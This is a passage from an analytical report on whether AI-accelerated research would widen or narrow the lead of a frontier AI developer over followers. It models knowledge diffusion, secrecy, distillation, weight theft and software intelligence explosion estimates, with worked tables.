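The toy model treats all ideas as equally easy to discover. Another commenter on the review objected that the more advanced ideas in a field usually take more time and resources. Kokotajlo agreed and had not modelled this, but he doubted that it strongly contradicted his model.

If everyone keeps their progress to themselves, the leader's lead in months stays the same. The capability gap still narrows when progress gets harder, just as two cars climbing the same hill three seconds apart get closer together where they slow down but remain three seconds apart.

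When most progress is public, ideas becoming harder to find is a bigger problem for the leader. It can add to its hoard only by finding ideas that nobody else has found, and rivals may rediscover its older ideas once public research has made them easier to find. Suppose the follower in the tenfold example rediscovers 60 of the leader's hoarded ideas each year. After a year, the gap is 340 ideas instead of 400, and the lead is 0.35 years instead of 0.44. If the follower rediscovers 100 a year, the gap doesn't grow.

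The commenter was more interested in how uneven progress would become. Each capability has its own easy ideas, so a project that starts a new line of research should advance in a burst and then level off. Projects start with different strengths, so their bursts would come in different capabilities. A project could then gain an overwhelming lead in one important capability (the commenter called this a "tall" advantage) without being ahead overall. Kokotajlo thought that if taking over the world requires many capabilities, the bursts might average out and leave the projects fairly even, though he said he didn't know. If one capability is enough, a gap measured in total ideas could badly understate the leader's advantage.

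Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that markets, not laboratories, hold back economic growth in the United States, because innovative firms struggle to bring their inventions to market and win market share. Even if this is correct for the economy as a whole, ideas in AI research could still become harder to find.

### Secrecy while research speeds up

So far the shared part of progress has stayed constant as the pace rises, but it may well fall. A commenter on the review argued that AI could speed up technical research far more than the factors that govern leaks, theft and spying, because many of those factors are social. If a project's ability to keep secrets stays about the same while its research accelerates, the project can keep more and more ideas to itself.

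Suppose that five of the leader's hoarded ideas leak each year, whatever the pace. Before the speed-up this is half of the ten private ideas it produces. After a tenfold speed-up it is one in twenty. The part of the leader's progress that stays private therefore rises from 5 percent to 9.5 percent, although the leader has not become any better at keeping secrets. Kokotajlo had argued in 2019 that leaks would speed up only a little, and he agreed that this would help the leader. He was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead, but thought a decisive advantage "more likely this time around than it was in the past... probably". (Whether leaks would in fact stay so slow is a separate matter.)

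AI companies currently seem to have few secrets that matter for long. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that an employee's inside information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Their estimate covers information that helps to make AI safe, and they write from the position of a well-connected outsider, so the figure is weak evidence of how far behind a rival company is.

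Buck and Anders expect the leader to become more secretive as progress accelerates. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model, and kept the progress behind its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Competition now pushes companies to release models soon after they finish them. A company would feel less of this pressure if it was confident of its lead because its AI was speeding up the company's research. It could keep its best models for internal use and sell weaker ones.

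Human employees have often been the weak point in corporate secrecy. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that if AI systems replace most of the engineers and researchers, an AI workforce may keep secrets better than a human one. This is a response to people who believe that no company could hide an intelligence explosion, since hundreds of its staff would know about it. If the paper is right, automating research would speed it up and also make more of it private.

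### Who benefits when AI speeds up research

An acceleration is shared if all parties work faster, for instance because anyone can rent an AI system that does research, and private if only one party does. In the tenfold example, suppose that only the leader speeds up and that it keeps its extra ideas to itself. It gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the follower still gains 90. After a year the gap is 1,210 ideas, which the follower would need more than 13 years to gain at its present pace. When both sped up and 90 percent of progress was shared, the leader worked just as fast, but the follower needed about five months to cover its gap.

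In a short forum post, Whitfill questions the common assumption that only the company that builds an AI would benefit from the acceleration it brings. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A follower with access to GPT-8 could use it to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop the earlier models. Whitfill asks how OpenAI could legally or technically prevent this.

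Replies to the post suggest that OpenAI could keep its best models internal and sell less capable or narrower ones. If AI research takes a lot of computing power, OpenAI could also limit how much outsiders use a model. Companies already take similar precautions. For example, OpenAI hides the full reasoning of some models so that competitors can't train on it. Another reply points out that someone might steal the model, which would let the thief share in the acceleration.

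Selling the best model wouldn't make the acceleration fully shared either. Epoch AI notes that companies with more computing power can run more copies of the best AI systems on their own research. In April 2026 it judged the resulting speed-up "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. Copying also helps the leading companies, which study the methods their poorer rivals publish and hire researchers from universities.

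*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much progress was shared in the years before AI did much of the research. It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model, it estimates how much of the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, came from computing power, advances common to the whole field, the developer's own methods and the peculiarities of the model. Over the period, shared advances made training 7.5 times as efficient, while the computing power behind the best models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000.

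Most of the progress at the frontier therefore came from computing power rather than from ideas, whether published or hoarded. Two parties can use the same idea at once but not the same chip, so in Kokotajlo's analogy computing power belongs to each car's engine and not to the wind. Shared advances account for only about a fifth of the two factors combined, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. The true share is probably higher, because a factor of 5,000 very likely overstates the growth in computing power at the real frontier. The best early model in the comparison is Meta's Llama 2 70B, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which was stronger and trained with more computing power.

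Ideas mattered much more for small, efficient models. Among the major developers, the computing power needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50, and Mertens and colleagues attribute this about equally to shared advances and to the developers' own methods. That is closer to the 50 percent row of the table than to Kokotajlo's 90 percent. Their method may miss some secrets because it assumes that each developer's advantage stays constant over the whole period. If a company discovered a new technique halfway through, the method would partly treat its effect as a peculiarity of the company's later models.

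Some economic models assume that all such advances are shared. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how cheaper AI systems catch up with the frontier, assumes that every developer benefits from better hardware and algorithms. It acknowledges that leading companies may keep some advances to themselves, which would slow the catching up, but argues that its result still holds in the long run unless shared progress stops entirely. In Kokotajlo's toy model, by contrast, the gap keeps growing even when 90 percent of progress is shared. The follower's stock of ideas approaches 90 percent of the leader's, but the leader still gets 100 ideas further ahead every year.

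## How fast knowledge must spread to keep the gap bounded

In Kokotajlo's toy model, an idea is either public from the start or secret for good, but most real secrets get out after a while. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower eventually learns everything the leader knows, so the size of the gap depends on how long this takes.

### The resting gap

The follower in Gan's model moves at speed a + dG, where a is the speed of its own research, d is the diffusion rate and G is the capability gap. If the leader moves at speed v, the gap grows by v − a − dG per month.

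Suppose the leader gains 10 points a month, the follower's own research yields 4, and d is 0.1. If the gap is 30 points, diffusion adds 3, the follower gains 7 in all, and the gap widens by 3. If the gap is 90 points, diffusion adds 9, the follower gains 13, and the gap narrows by 3. At 60 points both sides gain 10 a month and the gap stays where it is. Setting the change to zero gives this resting gap in general:

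G = (v − a)/d

Whether the gap starts above or below this level, it moves towards it, covering half of the remaining distance every 0.69/d months, or about seven months in the example. As long as speeds are constant, any amount of diffusion keeps the gap bounded. But diffusion alone never closes the gap, because less knowledge flows as it gets smaller.

For a follower that does no research of its own, 1/d is the average delay, in months, before an advance arrives. At Gan's baseline rate of 10.6 percent a month, that is 9.4 months. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the limiting case of no delay, in which AI companies all publish their findings immediately. None of them can get ahead by moving faster, so they lose much of their reason to hurry. In that model, three racing companies get through takeoff in 18 months. A common limit on research would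 stretch this to 69 months, and companies that publish everything slow to that pace without a limit.

### When the leader speeds up

Gan derives the resting gap for a leader that moves at constant speed. The results below for a leader that speeds up come from further arithmetic on the same equation, not from Gan.

Suppose the follower's own research always runs at a fraction k of the leader's speed. The gap settles at (1 − k)v/d, and dividing by v gives a lead of (1 − k)/d months, which doesn't depend on the leader's speed. With d at 0.106, a follower that only imitates (k = 0) ends up 9.4 months behind. A follower whose own research runs at half the leader's speed ends up 4.7 months behind. (At a steady pace, a lag of seven months, the average that Epoch AI found for Chinese models since 2023, would correspond to a k of about a quarter.)

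If all research becomes ten times as fast while d stays the same, the gap eventually grows tenfold and the lead returns to its old length. This adjustment takes longer than the whole takeoff does in some forecasts. For a pure imitator, the gap is 5.5 times its old size after six and a half months and 7.5 times after a year. The lead first drops from 9.4 months to less than four, because the follower quickly gets through the progress the leader made before the speed-up. It recovers to 90 percent of its old length by about month 21. So the lead is shorter a few months after the speed-up, as Kokotajlo describes, but almost unchanged after two years.

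To keep the gap at its old size, d would also have to rise tenfold, to 1.06. (The rate can exceed 1 because it applies continuously. At 1.06, about two thirds of a fixed gap closes in a month.) The imitator would then be four weeks behind instead of nine months.

If the leader's speed keeps growing, at a rate r, the resting gap grows too and the actual gap never reaches it. For a pure imitator the gap approaches v/(r + d), so it grows in proportion to the leader's speed. The leader covers a distance of v(1 − e^(−rL))/r in its last L months. Setting the two equal gives the lead:

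L = ln(1 + r/d)/r

| Leader's speed doubles every | Lead of a pure imitator | Growth of the gap in a year |
|---|---|---|
| never | 9.4 months | none |
| 12 months | 7.5 months | 2-fold |
| 4 months | 5.6 months | 8-fold |
| 2 months | 4.2 months | 64-fold |
| 1 month | 2.9 months | about 4,100-fold |

All rows use a d of 0.106. Acceleration shortens the lead, but by much less than it widens the gap. If the pace of progress doubles every four months, the lead falls from 9.4 to 5.6 months and then stays there, while the gap doubles every four months for as long as the acceleration lasts. To keep the gap constant, d would also have to double every four months, and the lead would then halve with each doubling.

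### When better AI speeds up research

So far the follower's own research has run at a fixed fraction of the leader's speed. But if AI does the research, the side with the better AI also works faster, which widens the gap further.

Research becomes ten times as productive over the whole of Gan's index. If two parties have equal computing power and one leads by a small gap G, the leader therefore advances faster by about 2.3vG, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten. Diffusion narrows the gap by dG. The gap widens when 2.3v is greater than d, meaning that rising capability speeds up research by a larger percentage each month than the percentage of the gap that diffusion closes.

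At the start of Gan's takeoff, the leader moves at 0.0123 of the index a month. Feedback then widens a small gap at a rate of 2.8 percent a month, while diffusion narrows it at 10.6 percent, so the gap shrinks. The two rates are equal once the leader's speed has risen about 3.7-fold. With Gan's parameters, this happens near month 11.7 of 18, when the leader has covered only 28 percent of the index. By the end, the leader moves at 28 times its starting speed, feedback widens the gap at 80 percent a month, and a small gap doubles in about a month.

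Two equally equipped rivals could thus converge for most of a year and then diverge. As long as the gap stays small, two factors determine how much it changes over the whole takeoff. Feedback multiplies it by ten, the same factor by which research becomes more productive, however long takeoff lasts. Diffusion shrinks it by a factor that depends on the length of takeoff. In 18 months, diffusion at 10.6 percent a month cuts a gap to 15 percent of its size, so with both effects the gap ends up about 1.5 times as large as it began. In a six-month takeoff, it ends up more than five times as large. The break-even length is just under 22 months. For the gap to be no larger at the end than at the start, the diffusion rate d must be at least 2.3 divided by the length of takeoff in months. That is 13 percent a month for an 18-month takeoff, 38 percent for six months and 77 percent for three.

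The follower in Gan's baseline case is not equally equipped. At the same capability and date, its own research would run at only 13 percent of the leader's speed, and it starts six months behind. Working through the equation month by month with Gan's parameters gives the following path:

| Month of takeoff | Leader's speed (start = 1) | Capability gap | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.058 | 6.0 months |
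| 6 | 1.8 | 0.10 | 5.9 months |
| 12 | 3.9 | 0.19 | 5.7 months |
| 18 | 28 | 0.64 | 4.9 months |

The lead shrinks by about a month, while the capability gap grows elevenfold. The leader's advantage in research productivity also grows, from a factor of 1.14 to a factor of 4.4.

To keep the gap at 0.058 throughout, d would have to rise from 0.19 at the start to 5.3 at the end. For a pure imitator, the average delay would have to fall from more than five months to less than six days.

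### Where the 10.6 percent comes from

Gan derives d from a lead and a catch-up time that are both judgements in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The forecasting group puts China four to eight months behind the United States and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. A follower that relied only on its own research would need no longer than its lag to catch up. If a follower needs twice as long, much of its progress must have come from the leader.

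This inference is sensitive to the lag. In a simplified version with constant speeds, Gan finds that diffusion supplies 58 percent of the progress of a follower eight months behind, 80 percent at six months, and 94 percent at four. By the same formula, d would be roughly 7, 13 and 24 percent a month for these lags. The baseline figure of 10.6 percent also assumes a six-month lag, but with accelerating progress. At 7 percent, feedback between equally equipped rivals overtakes diffusion when the leader's speed has risen 2.6-fold, and at 24 percent only when it has risen more than eightfold.

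The baseline also implies that the follower's own research is very weak, equal by Gan's account to what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would produce. That is low for China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that, even with tighter export controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, which puts China at around 9 percent. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a follower with 9 percent would work at 30 percent of the leader's speed. It would then need a d of only about 7.5 percent to stay six months behind, and would catch up with a halted leader in about nine months. Either AI Futures Project's one-year catch-up time is too long, or Chinese companies get much less out of their chips than the square-root rule implies. If the year is too long, diffusion is weaker than the baseline assumes.

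### Whether knowledge would spread faster too

A constant d is already a fairly strong assumption about leaks. It means that ten times as much capability leaks each month when the gap is ten times as wide. If only a fixed amount leaked each month, the gap would not settle at any level, and a leader that sped up would keep pulling further ahead.

Some channels carry more capability when progress is fast. *How useful is the information you get* points out that two months of inside information might represent far more progress during an intelligence explosion. An engineer who changes employers would then bring more capability, even if such moves were no more frequent than before. That is enough to keep d constant, but for d to rise, knowledge has to arrive sooner.

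Knowledge spreads fastest through publication. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought thinks that this alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. But a leader that expects its secrets to be valuable can stop publishing such details.

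Stopping people from talking is harder. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the American research institute RAND, notes that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some insights, so computer security alone cannot protect them. In the chapter *Lock down the labs* of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that a spy could go to a party in San Francisco or look through the office windows. RAND recommends dividing the knowledge up so that few employees hold a complete insight. The stricter levels of protection would substantially restrict ordinary research, which would presumably slow the leader down. RAND equates improvements in algorithms with a threefold gain in effective computing power each year, so a rival that missed a year of them would need three times as many chips for the same result.

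Rivals can also learn from the model itself. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models for distillation, and they use American models to speed up their research. Anthropic thinks that stopping this, and closing the loopholes through which China gets American chips, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic sells the models that its rivals copy and campaigns for these restrictions, so it has reasons to see this copying as important. AI Futures Project, which doesn't sell models, also attributes much of China's progress to distillation and to algorithms that Americans discovered.

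Distillation could speed up along with the leader, since a rival can start collecting outputs on the day a model comes out. But the rival can copy only what the leader releases. If the leader keeps its best model for its own research, distillation can bring the rival only up to the level of the model the leader sells. Distillation also takes computing power, as Anthropic acknowledges. Gan's equation leaves this out, because its d does not depend on how many chips the follower has.

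Kokotajlo doubts that leaks and spying would keep pace with faster AI progress, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He also expects no matching rise in the pressure to sell, because DeepMind had never made a profit when he wrote and its parent company kept paying. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, as spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints past customs, but he considers a whole economy much leakier than an AI project.

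His case becomes stronger once AI systems replace the employees who might leak. The leader's AI would probably also be better at defending the leader's networks than the follower's AI is at breaking into them. On this view, d would fall as progress speeds up, perhaps almost to zero.

Davidson expects a lot of knowledge to spread by default, because the leader will want to sell abroad. AI supplies thinking, which is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. He imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build new robots in German factories. American companies would compete fiercely for such deals, and the new technology would be abroad from the start, where buyers could take the machines apart and study them. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that make its own country richer, and it might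 lose the business to China. Davidson thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort. He says he is least sure about this part of his argument, and he allows that companies might instruct their AI systems not to help customers copy anything.

The two arguments are partly about different knowledge. The owner of a factory that makes advanced robots learns a lot about robots but very little about how to train the next AI model. Davidson's argument matters most for whether other economies can keep up, which is a separate question from the AI gap. It is relevant to that gap mainly because a company that sells its best model abroad also exposes the model to distillation and lets foreign researchers work with it.

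The speed of copying should rise with the follower's capability, not the leader's, because the follower does the copying. A copier starts with clues, so if both sides had equally good AI, copying should speed up at least as much as inventing from scratch. But the follower has worse AI. If its engineers worked at human speed, they would need months to take apart a new product, and by then the leader would have moved on. The follower's AI lets it copy faster than that.

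The next table shows four runs of Gan's baseline takeoff that differ only in what happens to d. The runs are calculated from Gan's equation and do not appear in the paper.

| Diffusion rate during takeoff | Rate at the end, per month | Gap at the end | Lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops to zero at the start | 0 | 1.01 | 19 months |
| Stays constant | 0.106 | 0.64 | 4.9 months |
| Rises with the research productivity of the follower's AI | 0.46 | 0.42 | 2.2 months |
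| Rises with the leader's speed | 3.0 | 0.10 | 10 days |

The gap stops growing only in the last case, where it rises from 0.058 to 0.10 and then stays there. The follower would have to absorb the leader's discoveries within about ten days, at a time when its own AI is no longer the best available. That seems very unlikely unless the leader publishes its work or sells its newest models without delay. The third case is probably closer to what Davidson's argument supports for AI research. In that case, the gap still grows about sevenfold, while the lead in months falls by almost two thirds. If Kokotajlo is right that leaks stop completely, the lead in months grows too, because this follower has too little computing power to repeat the leader's progress as quickly as the leader made it.

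None of the four cases includes the theft of a finished model. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model itself, so the gap closes at once. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. For that reason, AI Futures Project warns that a race to superhuman AI could end with China getting the same capabilities right after American companies do.

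How much a single theft helps depends on when it happens. Suppose Gan's follower steals the leader's best model at month 12 and can use it at once, with d constant at 0.106. The follower draws level with the leader, but it still has far less computing power for research, so by month 18 the gap is back to 0.53, compared with 0.64 if it had stolen nothing. A theft at month 17 leaves a gap of only 0.21 at month 18. An early theft helps much more if the thief has as many chips as the leader, because two equally equipped parties with the same model progress at the same speed. To keep the gap small, a thief with fewer chips has to steal repeatedly or steal late.

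The leader's security therefore matters most towards the end of takeoff, when the leader has the least time to improve it. AI Futures Project suggests that American companies might end up further ahead of China at superhuman levels of AI if they slowed down first and used the time to secure their models.

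## How strongly AI progress could accelerate, and for how long

This report has so far assumed a size for the speed-up. The actual size depends on two opposing tendencies: AI systems get better at finding improvements to AI, while the remaining improvements get harder to find.

### When each doubling of software comes sooner than the last

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider a case in which AI systems do all AI research using a fixed stock of chips. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, data and training methods. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so each improvement allows more researchers to work on the next one.

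Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done on it doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled by then, so every doubling takes the same time. Without new chips, the loop accelerates only if r is greater than 1, because each doubling then takes less than twice as much research as the one before and so takes less time.

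The table applies this rule to a leader whose first software doubling takes three months. The follower follows exactly the same path three months later. The figures are calculated from the rule and do not come from Eth and Davidson.

| r | Time the tenth doubling takes | Leader's software relative to follower's, after the first doubling | After the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 2 times | 1.15 times |
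| 1.0 | 3 months | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 1 month | 2 times | 6 times |
| 2.0 | 4 days | 2 times | over 100 times |

The same three-month lead can therefore shrink to almost nothing or grow to a factor of 100, depending on r, which researchers can estimate only roughly. Eth and Davidson conclude from the historical record that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of research. Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 follow-up report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, uses a central value of 1.2 for r and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

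Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put r at about 1, on the dividing line. They assume that each year the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third and research effort triples. But they also list higher estimates of the efficiency gains, up to tenfold a year. With tenfold gains and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.

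An acceleration of this kind could start without anyone noticing. With r at 1.2, the second doubling takes only about ten days less than the first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the general point with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When this number is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next, even if nobody can see an acceleration yet. Progress can also be rapid when the number is below 1, for instance if companies are buying many chips.

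### Several years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, to which both chips and software contribute, but the explosion would have to produce the same progress through software alone.

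Their answer depends on r, on how much faster progress becomes as soon as AI does all the research, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. A high r matters little if software is already close to those limits.

The percentages apply only if AI systems can take over AI research completely. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a more cautious forecast from August 2025, in which experts gave a median chance of 20 percent, and experienced forecasters 8 percent, that growth in effective computing power (chips and software combined) would triple by 2029. The two sets of estimates are compatible because the forecast has a deadline and includes the possibility that AI doesn't automate the research in time.

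At three times today's pace, a three-month lead equals nine months of progress at today's pace, and a six-month lead equals 18 months. At ten times today's pace, the same leads equal two and a half years and five years. This assumes the leader has kept up the faster pace for the whole lead.

### Epoch's index since 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is the most useful scale for such comparisons, because it covers many kinds of test and has no maximum. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it combines 37 benchmarks. Models don't need to be tested on all of them. Globaia, a website that charts the index, explains that Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from models tested on several of them, then gives each model a single score. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only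 differences between scores are meaningful.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Its later calculation shows a linear rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. A six-month lead therefore meant a gap of about 4 points before the change and about 7 points since. Because the recent rise has been linear, a lead of a given number of months has meant roughly the same gap in points in 2026 as in 2025.

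Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the speed-up of 2024 to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success. The speed-up doesn't seem to have come from AI doing AI research. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following months. For three of four measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models.

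Several curves that keep accelerating also predicted well, so the data do not prove that the present line will stay straight. Nor did the speed-up extend to everything. All three measures that showed it rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. (Epoch had only about a year of data on it from before reasoning models.)

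GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, tops the index with 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That is 16 more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier, or about 15 a year, a pace that had hardly changed among the best public models.

If progress ran at three times a pace of 14 points a year, a six-month lead would equal 21 points, slightly less than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At ten times the 14-point pace, a three-month lead would equal 35 points, the gap between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. A six-month lead would equal 70 points. The only models that far below GPT-6 Astra are small or early ones, such as the smallest version of Meta's first LLaMA.

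### How much AI speeds up research today

AI companies are using a lot more AI in their own research. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the daily cost of the median researcher's AI use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures measure AI use, which could grow much faster than the discoveries researchers make with it.

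Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 4.5 points. They calculate that if r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research productivity, which is roughly 15 percent more productivity per point.

They compare this with Anthropic's experience. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic's staff estimated in spring 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive. If the 16-point gain accounted for all of that increase, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. To meet the condition, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

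Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that research output rises by less than researchers' productivity, because labour is only one of the inputs to research. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold, which is only 2 to 4 percent per point when spread over the same 16 points.

The 15 percent threshold is no more certain than the 9 percent figure. It assumes that software efficiency triples each year. If efficiency grew tenfold instead, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and Anthropic's fourfold figure would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though a twofold gain would still fall short. The threshold would rise if research effort has been growing more than threefold a year, as OpenAI's heavy use of coding models suggests. It is therefore plausible that the loop is still too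 weak, but that conclusion depends on the more modest estimates being right.

The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably help more per point than earlier ones did. In Anthropic's experiment on research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model made a better choice than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. A loop that was too weak on average could become strong enough with the next few models, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out.

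In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration of its progress. This does not contradict the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found in the company's internal data, because METR's figure describes how much faster the models improved, whatever the cause. More chips, more staff or a better training method could account for part of the speed-up.

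Some of it may also be catching up. On Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025, and about 22 a year from then until June 2026. That is a speed-up of 1.7, not far from METR's result. But at the start of the faster period Anthropic was 3 points behind the best model in the world, and at the end it had the best one. Anthropic therefore accelerated much more than the frontier did. (The uncertainty in the latest score, about 3 points either way, makes the 1.7 very approximate.)

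Todd thinks AI has made the industry's researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. One unusually good model might simply reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, which its developer couldn't repeat every few months.

### What would end the acceleration

An average value of r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The loop would stall if they suddenly got so much harder to find that r fell below 1. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot quickly picks the low apples but can't reach the rest. In this model, a new agent brings a burst of improvements, after which progress depends on people or a better agent.

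METR tested six AI models as agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and the easy improvements were mostly gone. The Decoder reports METR's rough estimate that each further one percent takes about 16 hours of human work. The models started from a recent record and could spend up to $10,000 each, but they made only small gains. Because this is one narrow and already heavily improved task, the result probably understates what agents can do in newer areas of research.

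Chips are another limit. A company can multiply its AI researchers through better software, but they must share the chips it uses for experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into experiments and other preliminary work, and only 10 percent into the final training of its models. If researchers need ever more experiments to make use of their ideas, additional researchers will mostly wait for chips. Attempts to measure how far research labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

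Eth and Davidson accept that experiments need a lot of compute and that training a model from scratch takes months, but they think companies could work around both problems. Better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need. If software became four times as efficient, a training run that takes three months today would take about three weeks. This shortens the cycle only if the company trains an equally capable model instead of using the gain to train a better one.

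Some algorithms may also work only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements helped the largest training runs most. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough computing power to exploit them. Automated researchers could then discover many excellent algorithms that would bring no further gains until more chips arrived. But past improvements may instead have favored large training runs because companies expected to have more chips every year, so their researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without them.

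Software could also reach a point where little improvement is possible. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most. Gains are also limited if AI can improve only part of the process. Suppose two steps in training each take half of the computing power, and AI reduces one of them to almost none. The total computing power needed falls by almost half, and then the other step limits further gains. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will be better at some parts of AI research than at others.

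Progress might also accelerate only in a narrow range of abilities. AI can improve quickly at tasks with a clear score, such as making code run faster or proving theorems, and these abilities may be enough for AI to keep speeding up AI research. Judgement and the ability to learn in unfamiliar situations might improve much more slowly for lack of suitable data. The leader's advantage would then be enormous in programming and mathematics but modest elsewhere.

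None of these obstacles is certain to stop the loop early. In a 2026 note for METR, two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* say they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out an acceleration that is both rapid and long.

### What an early end does to the gap

If progress accelerates for a shorter time than the follower's lag, the gap never reaches its full size. The table shows the largest gap, in points on Epoch's index, for a burst after which progress returns to today's pace of 14 points a year. The follower goes through the same burst three or six months after the leader.

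| Length of the burst | 3 times the pace, 3-month lead | 3 times the pace, 6-month lead | 10 times the pace, 3-month lead | 10 times the pace, 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burst | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 1 month | 6 | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| 2 months | 8 | 12 | 25 | 28 |
| 6 months or more | 10.5 | 21 | 35 | 70 |

For a leader who is six months ahead, a tenfold speed-up that lasts only a month thus yields 18 points, less than a threefold speed-up that lasts six months. Forecasts of the peak pace are of little use for estimating the gap unless they also cover how long that pace will last.

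The length of the lead has little effect on the size of the gap when the burst is short. In a two-month burst at ten times the pace, doubling the lead from three months to six adds only 3 or 4 points. The longer lead mainly keeps the gap at its peak for longer. With a six-month lead, the gap stays at 28 points for four months, until the follower's own burst begins, compared with one month at the peak for a three-month lead.

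If the follower has enough chips to go as fast as the leader did, the gap is back to its old size two months after the follower starts its burst. If it can reach only five times today's pace, it needs four months to make the progress that the leader made in two. By then most of the capability gap has closed, but the follower is eight months behind instead of six, and it stays eight months behind at the normal pace.

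If software reaches a hard limit, a follower can eventually run the same software as the leader, and the remaining gap comes from chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two slower loops that might then continue the acceleration, one in which AI also designs better chips and one in which it also builds the factories and machines that produce them. Both could start gradually and still become very fast.

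They expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power in one company or country. The loop that includes chip production needs many industries across many countries, so they expect it to distribute power more widely. If its software explosion ended early, the leader would depend on suppliers that its followers could also use, unless it had gained control of those suppliers while it was ahead.

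## What the measured lags between AI developers show

The pace of progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in 2024. The capability gap should therefore have nearly doubled if followers stayed the same number of months behind, while the lag should have fallen by almost half if the gap stayed the same size. Several organisations have measured the lag, so we can check which is closer to what happened.

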